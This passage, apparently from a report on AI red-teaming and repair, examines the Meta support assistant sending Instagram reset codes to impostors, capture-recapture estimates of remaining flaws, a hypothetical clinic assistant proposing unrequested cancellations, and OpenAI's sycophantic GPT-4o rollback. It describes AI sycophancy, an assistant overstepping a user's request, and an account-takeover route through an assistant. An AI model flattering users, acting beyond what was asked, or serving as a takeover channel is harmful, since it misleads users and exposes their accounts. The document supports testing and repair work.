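Meta had a reason to blame a bug rather than its AI product, but its explanation fits the attack. The published request used no trickery, and a working check would have blocked it regardless of what the assistant had agreed to.

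| Method | Could it have found the flaw? |
|---|---|
| Access-control test of the whole system | Almost certainly, if the tester entered an unrelated email address |
| Review of the recovery code | Probably, if the reviewer followed the route from the assistant |
| Automated attacks on the model alone | Probably not, because the missing check was outside the model |
| STRIDE | It would prompt the team to consider an impostor, but someone would still have to test it |
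| Hostile persona | Quite possibly, for example with a character who steals and sells short usernames |
| STPA | Probably, because "sends a reset code to someone who does not own the account" is an unsafe control action |
| Usability test with locked-out users | Probably not, and it might have counted the flaw as a success |
| Monitoring reports after release | Yes, but perhaps only after the first thefts |

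Some people who are locked out of Instagram have also lost access to their old email account. In the usability test, one of them might well ask the assistant to send the code to a new address, get back in within minutes and tell the researcher how easy it was. Recovering an account through Meta's older support system could take weeks, so a team listening to frustrated users would have good reason to remove obstacles. Studying honest users could therefore have made the weakness more likely to survive, unless someone also asked who else might make the same request. Experienced support staff would be good to ask, since impostors have been trying to fool them for years.

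Meta had considered the risk of stolen accounts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026) quotes a March post in which the company promoted its AI support system as a way to prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious changes. It is unknown whether Meta's threat model also covered attackers using the assistant to steal accounts.

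Outside reports might have given an earlier warning. Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Meta says it discovered the weakness on 31 May. Someone who saw the discussion could have tried the method on a test account in a few minutes. But people post many boasts on such channels, and the true one is easy to pick out in hindsight.

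Every method in the table looks better in hindsight. The STRIDE analysis of the small clinic assistant produced 83 combinations, and an analysis of Instagram's recovery system would produce many more. An impostor asking for a reset would be one line in a long list, possibly marked as covered because the older recovery process already checked email addresses. A fairer test would be to give the March design to teams that had never heard of the attack, and count how many listed it, how many ranked it near the top and how many tried it. Such teams would be hard to find now because the case is so well known.

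Even so, the access-control test is the strongest candidate. It needs only one test account, one unrelated email address and a single request, and its result is unambiguous. Meta has not said whether it ran such a test. Wherever the assistant can act on a patient's behalf, the clinic's supplier should attempt the same action from the wrong account, both through the assistant and through the real software behind it.

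### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

These cases all concern weaknesses that somebody eventually found. If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

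Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in the clinic assistant, another finds 30, and six are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find every weakness, its 30 findings should also be about 30% of the total. The estimate is therefore:

20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The teams know of 20 + 30 − 6 = 44 weaknesses, which leaves about 56 undiscovered. If the overlap had been 18 instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 33, with 32 already known.

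The calculation assumes that a weakness found by one team is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. This assumption fails if the first team tests code and the second watches nurses, because each team will mostly find weaknesses that the other tends to miss. The overlap between their findings will then be small even if together they have found most of the weaknesses, and the formula will overestimate how many remain.

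Here is a case with exactly the same counts but a smaller true total:

| Kind of weakness | True total | Found by the technical team | Found by the human-centred team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the code or model | 20 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| In use or organisation | 50 | 4 | 25 | 2 |
| All | 70 | 20 | 30 | 6 |

The formula still gives 100, although the system has only 70 weaknesses, so the teams would think 56 remained when only 26 did. If the lists do not overlap at all, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

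One remedy is to apply the formula to each kind of weakness separately. This gives 16 × 5 ÷ 4 = 20 for the code and model and 4 × 25 ÷ 2 = 50 for use and organisation, which add up to the correct total of 70. But each calculation then depends on very few shared findings. If the teams had shared one weakness in use and organisation instead of two, the estimate for that kind would have risen from 50 to 100. Even without the split, an overlap of four instead of six would raise the first estimate from 100 to 150, and an overlap of eight would lower it to 75.

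The opposite error occurs when both teams find the same obvious problems. The PHP flaws are an extreme example. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with finding one flaw and the security company Wiz with independently finding both. The formula gives 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2, which would mean that PHP had no other critical flaws. This estimate is unreliable because the numbers are tiny and Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had helped Calif, so the two searches probably missed some of the same flaws.

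Before using the formula, the teams also have to agree on what counts as the same weakness. A technical tester might report that the log records a shared login, while a researcher reports that nurses leave a colleague's session open. A strict judge would count these as two weaknesses and a lenient judge as one, and a few such decisions could change the estimate by half. The judge should also remove false alarms first, because they usually appear on only one list and inflate the estimated total.

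Comparing the lists may be the most useful part of the exercise for the clinic. If the technical team missed 23 of the 25 human weaknesses that the other team found, as in the example, the clinic has a good reason to keep paying for both. The estimated total is better treated as a warning than as a measurement, and it leaves out any weakness that neither method can find.

### The comparison nobody has run

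Counting findings from two existing reports would not settle which kind of testing is better. The teams may have had different budgets, tested different versions or stopped at different times. A controlled comparison would need to fix these things in advance:

1. Use several complete AI systems, each with its real interface, tools and working procedures, and freeze the version for the length of the study.
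2. Assign teams at random to technical testing, human-centred testing or an equal mixture of the two.
3. Give every team the same total budget, including the cost of participants and computing.
4. Plant some known weaknesses of different kinds, and record the unplanned ones that teams find as well.
5. Have judges who do not know which method produced a finding decide whether it is real, how severe it is and whether it duplicates another.
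6. Follow the systems after release and record the problems that every team missed.

The fourth step needs particular care because the people who plant the weaknesses can decide the result, for example by choosing ten faulty permission checks, which would favour the technical teams, or ten misleading labels, which would favour the human-centred ones. Planted weaknesses are still useful for measuring how often teams miss a weakness that is known to exist. A panel from both professions could choose them, and the researchers should report results for each kind of weakness as well as the overall result.

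The last step is also complicated because a responsible supplier would fix serious findings before release, so those weaknesses would never cause incidents that confirmed they were real. Judges would have to assess them beforehand, and later incidents would mainly show weaknesses that everyone had missed.

The study would also need roughly 51 teams, 17 for each of the three methods. That would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 20 percentage points between two methods in the share of weaknesses found, if teams using the same method typically differ by about 20 points. The Software Engineering Institute's comparison of threat-modelling methods reached a similar size, so this is feasible, but many of its participants were students. Hiring 51 professional teams and recruiting nurses for two-thirds of them would be expensive.

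The supplier cares more about where to spend the next week of testing, and a smaller study could answer that. Two technical testers and two human-centred researchers could each examine the same assistant for a week, then read each other's findings and spend a second week however they liked. If the technical testers found little new in the second week while the researchers kept finding serious problems, the supplier would know to fund more human-centred research on that product. The study would cover only one case with four people, and the result might change when the model changed.

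The mixture of methods could be the most interesting result. Human-centred findings can give technical testers a goal, as in the example of the controlling partner, and researchers can use technical findings to identify which of the nurses' mistakes would be most dangerous. In experiments on dangerous commands, a classifier caught far more than human reviewers did, so a mixed team would also have to learn which judgements to leave to software. The available data do not show whether mixed teams find more than two separate teams with the same budget.

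## From a reported weakness to a repair

Someone has to repair a weakness, whichever method was used to find it. Suppose a patient arrives at the clinic to see a heart specialist and the receptionist finds no appointment. The log shows that the patient had asked only to move a blood test, but the assistant had also proposed cancelling the specialist appointment and a nurse had approved it. The receptionist tells the supplier, which has to decide who should handle the report (triage), reproduce the failure, rate its severity, choose a repair and retest.

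### Triage and reproduction

An engineer can do little with a report that reads only "the AI cancelled an appointment". Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, the product the person used it through, and the location, because laws differ. Of these details, most reporting forms cover only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, because that affects how quickly they must act. Only two of the 12 systems collect this information.

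Software can collect some of this automatically. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google directs complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product because the button records the user's context and the model version. But the receptionist at the clinic never sees the approval screen, so a button there would not help. A better form would ask for the patient's name and the date of the lost appointment, and the software would use these to find the matching message, proposal and approval in the log.

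The supplier should open two linked reports, one about the assistant's proposal and one about the nurse's approval. With a single report, an engineer might correct the assistant's instructions and close the case while nurses kept approving other cancellations that nobody had requested.

The proposal is the easier half to reproduce. An engineer can send the patient's message to a test copy 100 times. If the assistant proposes the cancellation 10 times, a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of missing the failure, and the engineer would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. That failure rate is below the 50% threshold that OpenAI sets for prompt-injection reports, but a supplier with 500 clinics could still encounter the failure every day.

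The approval is much harder to reproduce. The nurse who made the mistake now knows about it and will look for cancellations. Other nurses may behave differently, especially in a quiet test room without 40 drafts waiting. If 12 nurses all catch the cancellation on a calm morning, that is weak evidence that they would catch it on a Friday afternoon. Engineers often close reports they cannot reproduce, which is reasonable for a crash but would discard many real findings about people.

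### Rating severity

Security teams can rate a software flaw by fairly stable properties, such as whether an attacker needs a password. But the severity of a lost appointment depends mainly on whose appointment it was. The same line of code can cause one patient to lose a routine check-up, which is a nuisance, and another to lose an appointment with a heart specialist, which could be fatal.

It makes sense to rate the worst plausible outcome first, then ask how many patients could suffer it and whether anyone would notice in time. At least two people should do this separately, because experts disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies about serious mental-health problems. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected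 if two people tossed coins.

The rules of one OpenAI security bug bounty exclude model safety issues, partly because these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Often a weakness can't be directly fixed in the model, but it may have a discrete fix elsewhere in the system. For example, the clinic can change what happens after the assistant misunderstands a message, even though it can't prevent every misunderstanding.

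### The order of repairs

Safety engineers prefer repairs that do not depend on people staying alert. They first try to remove the dangerous function, then change the default, then add a technical barrier. Warnings come next, and training comes last. Article 9 of the EU AI Act follows a similar order.

| Repair | At the clinic | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | The assistant can no longer cancel appointments | Patients must telephone, which is hard for those who are deaf or cannot call during working hours |
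| Change the default | Existing appointments stay unless the nurse selects one to cancel | Nurses do more work, and some unwanted appointments stay in the diary while other patients wait |
| Add a barrier | The software holds each cancellation until the patient confirms it | Patients must answer another message, and a controlling partner could read it or reply |
| Warn | The screen says in red that the patient did not mention this appointment | Nurses read more warnings, including false ones |
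| Train | Nurses learn to check the diary before approving | Nurses spend time away from patients, and new staff need the same training |

Suppose the assistant proposes two unrequested cancellations a week and nurses miss half of them, so one patient a week loses an appointment. A warning that raises the nurses' catch rate from 50% to 70% would reduce the losses to 0.6 a week. A barrier that stops 90% of the unrequested cancellations would reduce them to 0.1, even if nurses still missed half of the rest. Anthropic made a similar choice when it replaced manual approval in Claude Code with a classifier by default.

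Organisations are often tempted to start at the bottom of the table because those repairs are quicker to make. The practice manager can email nurses a reminder this afternoon but has to wait for the supplier to set a new default.

The order is a guide to reliability, so it does not settle which repair is best overall. Removing cancellations altogether would push more patients onto busy telephone lines, and some would not turn up. Changing the default looks like the best choice here because it would stop most accidental losses without sending the patient a message that someone else might read. Until the new default arrives, the clinic could send an email reminder, provided it keeps the entry in its risk register open.

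### Retesting

A repair higher in the table is usually also easier to check. If the assistant no longer has permission to cancel anything, a tester can try a few cancellations and confirm that the calendar blocks them. If the supplier only rewrites the model's instructions, the engineer should replay the message many times. If the assistant doesn't fail in 100 attempts, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails on that message less than about 3% of the time. Other messages could still cause the same mistake.

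The supplier needs to test the warning with people. If 6 of 12 nurses missed the cancellation on the old screen and 3 of 12 other nurses miss it on the new one, the warning may have halved the error rate, but a useless warning would produce a difference at least that favourable about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the error rate from 50% to 25%, the supplier would need about 58 nurses for each screen.

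The retest also has to look for new faults. With the new default, the supplier should check that patients who ask to cancel still can, and that the diary does not fill with appointments nobody wants.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a company overriding a human-centred warning. The problem was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, that had each looked beneficial on its own. The update also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

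OpenAI tested the update before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to it, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems, but its release process had no evaluation for it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

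The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

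OpenAI then announced changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

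These commitments address the failure well because they give the testers' objections a formal role. But OpenAI still decides when a qualitative objection is strong enough to block a release, and outsiders cannot easily see the objections it overrules.

### How clear the warning was

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers the decision to favour the metrics over the testers' judgement the biggest mistake, but the testers' warning was weaker at the time than it looks in hindsight. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

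OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which one would need to know to judge the warning fairly. If they had doubts about 8 of 20 updates, and only 2 of those 8 caused serious problems, their doubts would have been justified one time in four. But someone who remembered only the 2 bad updates would think the testers were always right.

The decision was arguably still a mistake given what OpenAI knew. Its evaluations did not measure sycophancy, so they could not rule it out. The A/B test was little help either, because users may rate a model highly for being better or for flattering them. Only the testers' method could have detected the problem. OpenAI could have asked them for examples and had other people compare the old and new versions' answers without knowing which was which. That would have turned the testers' vague feeling into something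 an engineer could reproduce, probably within days.

The warning may also have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The employees were also speaking months later, when they knew which of their concerns had mattered.

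Users had given an even earlier sign in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud but not for psychological distress.

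### Whether the repair worked

Withdrawing the update did not remove the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The larger repair came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that standing instructions have less effect on a model than further training. The company therefore scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores to train GPT-5. The main model's sycophancy score on prepared conversations was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The figures from real users are more persuasive, but if OpenAI measured them with the same kind of scoring it used in training, they could miss any flattery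 that scoring overlooks.

This repair also had drawbacks for users. Some found GPT-5 cold, and others had grown attached to the model it replaced. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon promised to bring it back. The protests show that OpenAI should have planned for users losing GPT-4o, but not that removing it was wrong, since the people who valued its warmth may have included some of those most at risk from its flattery.

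Later research supports looking for new faults in a retest. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction greatly reduced sycophancy, but cold or paternalistic replies became more common in all eight. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while cold or paternalistic ones rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models that readily adopt a user's view also tend to accept information from a reliable source, so a fix may simply make a model less likely to accept either. A retest that measured only sycophancy would count the fix as a success in both cases.

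A newer model may not keep the improvement either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) finds that safety did not improve steadily across Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0.

### Timing, authority and incentives

OpenAI's testers at least reached the people making the decision. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied what happens to findings elsewhere by interviewing 15 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI.

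Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described tests just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive rework and a missed launch. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Managers of another team liked its invented disaster reports and considered using them for publicity. But when the team found that it could shut off the sensors supplying a weather-prediction system, the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it.

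Testers also tended to have little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People hired to test a system have better access to it than academic researchers, who often struggle to get their findings adopted, but may be no more able to delay its release.

Incentives affected what companies counted as a problem. An engineer at an online retailer said that being the safest company would worsen the customer experience, so the firm aimed to be "the second least" compliant and avoid regulators' attention. Other testers worked mainly from lists of banned words, which would not help them notice a misleading reply that used only permitted words. A manager told one team not to reuse published attacks because "the engineers would have fixed it already", but the team could only confirm this by retesting.

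Some organisations did respond. When volunteers testing a therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the company arranged for a counsellor to follow up. A tester of a virtual make-up app said early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. An outside standard may therefore give testers some of the authority they lack inside the company.

More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of red teaming, and Ren and colleagues recruited some interviewees through other participants. Few managers took part, so the study mostly gives the testers' side of these disputes. Ren and colleagues also did not track how many findings led to repairs, so their study can explain how a company comes to ignore a finding, but not how often that happens. They recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper and the testers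 seem less disruptive. That is sensible, but early testing would not help much if nobody had the authority to act on the results.

### Whether repairs reduce harm

There is very little evidence that repairs prompted by human-centred findings reduce harm. In the Thai eye clinics, having specialists review rejected images had a modest benefit, sparing some patients a journey. For sycophancy, the evidence concerns what the chatbot writes. According to OpenAI, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. That is a good reason to expect less harm, but it does not show that fewer people had a crisis.

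The link between replies and harm is also less direct than it seems. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those who decided without the chatbot, probably because its replies still contained useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but left people no further apart than if they had no chatbot. This is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but we can learn little from it about someone who spends weeks discussing a delusion with a chatbot.

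The clinic's supplier could measure harm more directly, because lost appointments are easy to count. Suppose each of its 500 clinics loses one a week. The supplier could install the new default in 250 clinics, chosen at random, four weeks before the rest. If the repair prevented only a fifth of the losses, the updated clinics would lose about 800 appointments and the others about 1,000, a gap too large to be explained by chance if the clinics are otherwise similar. The supplier should count losses by comparing cancellations in the log with patients' messages, rather than counting complaints, because news of the repair might prompt more people to complain. It should not delay an urgent repair for this comparison, but suppliers often release updates in stages anyway.
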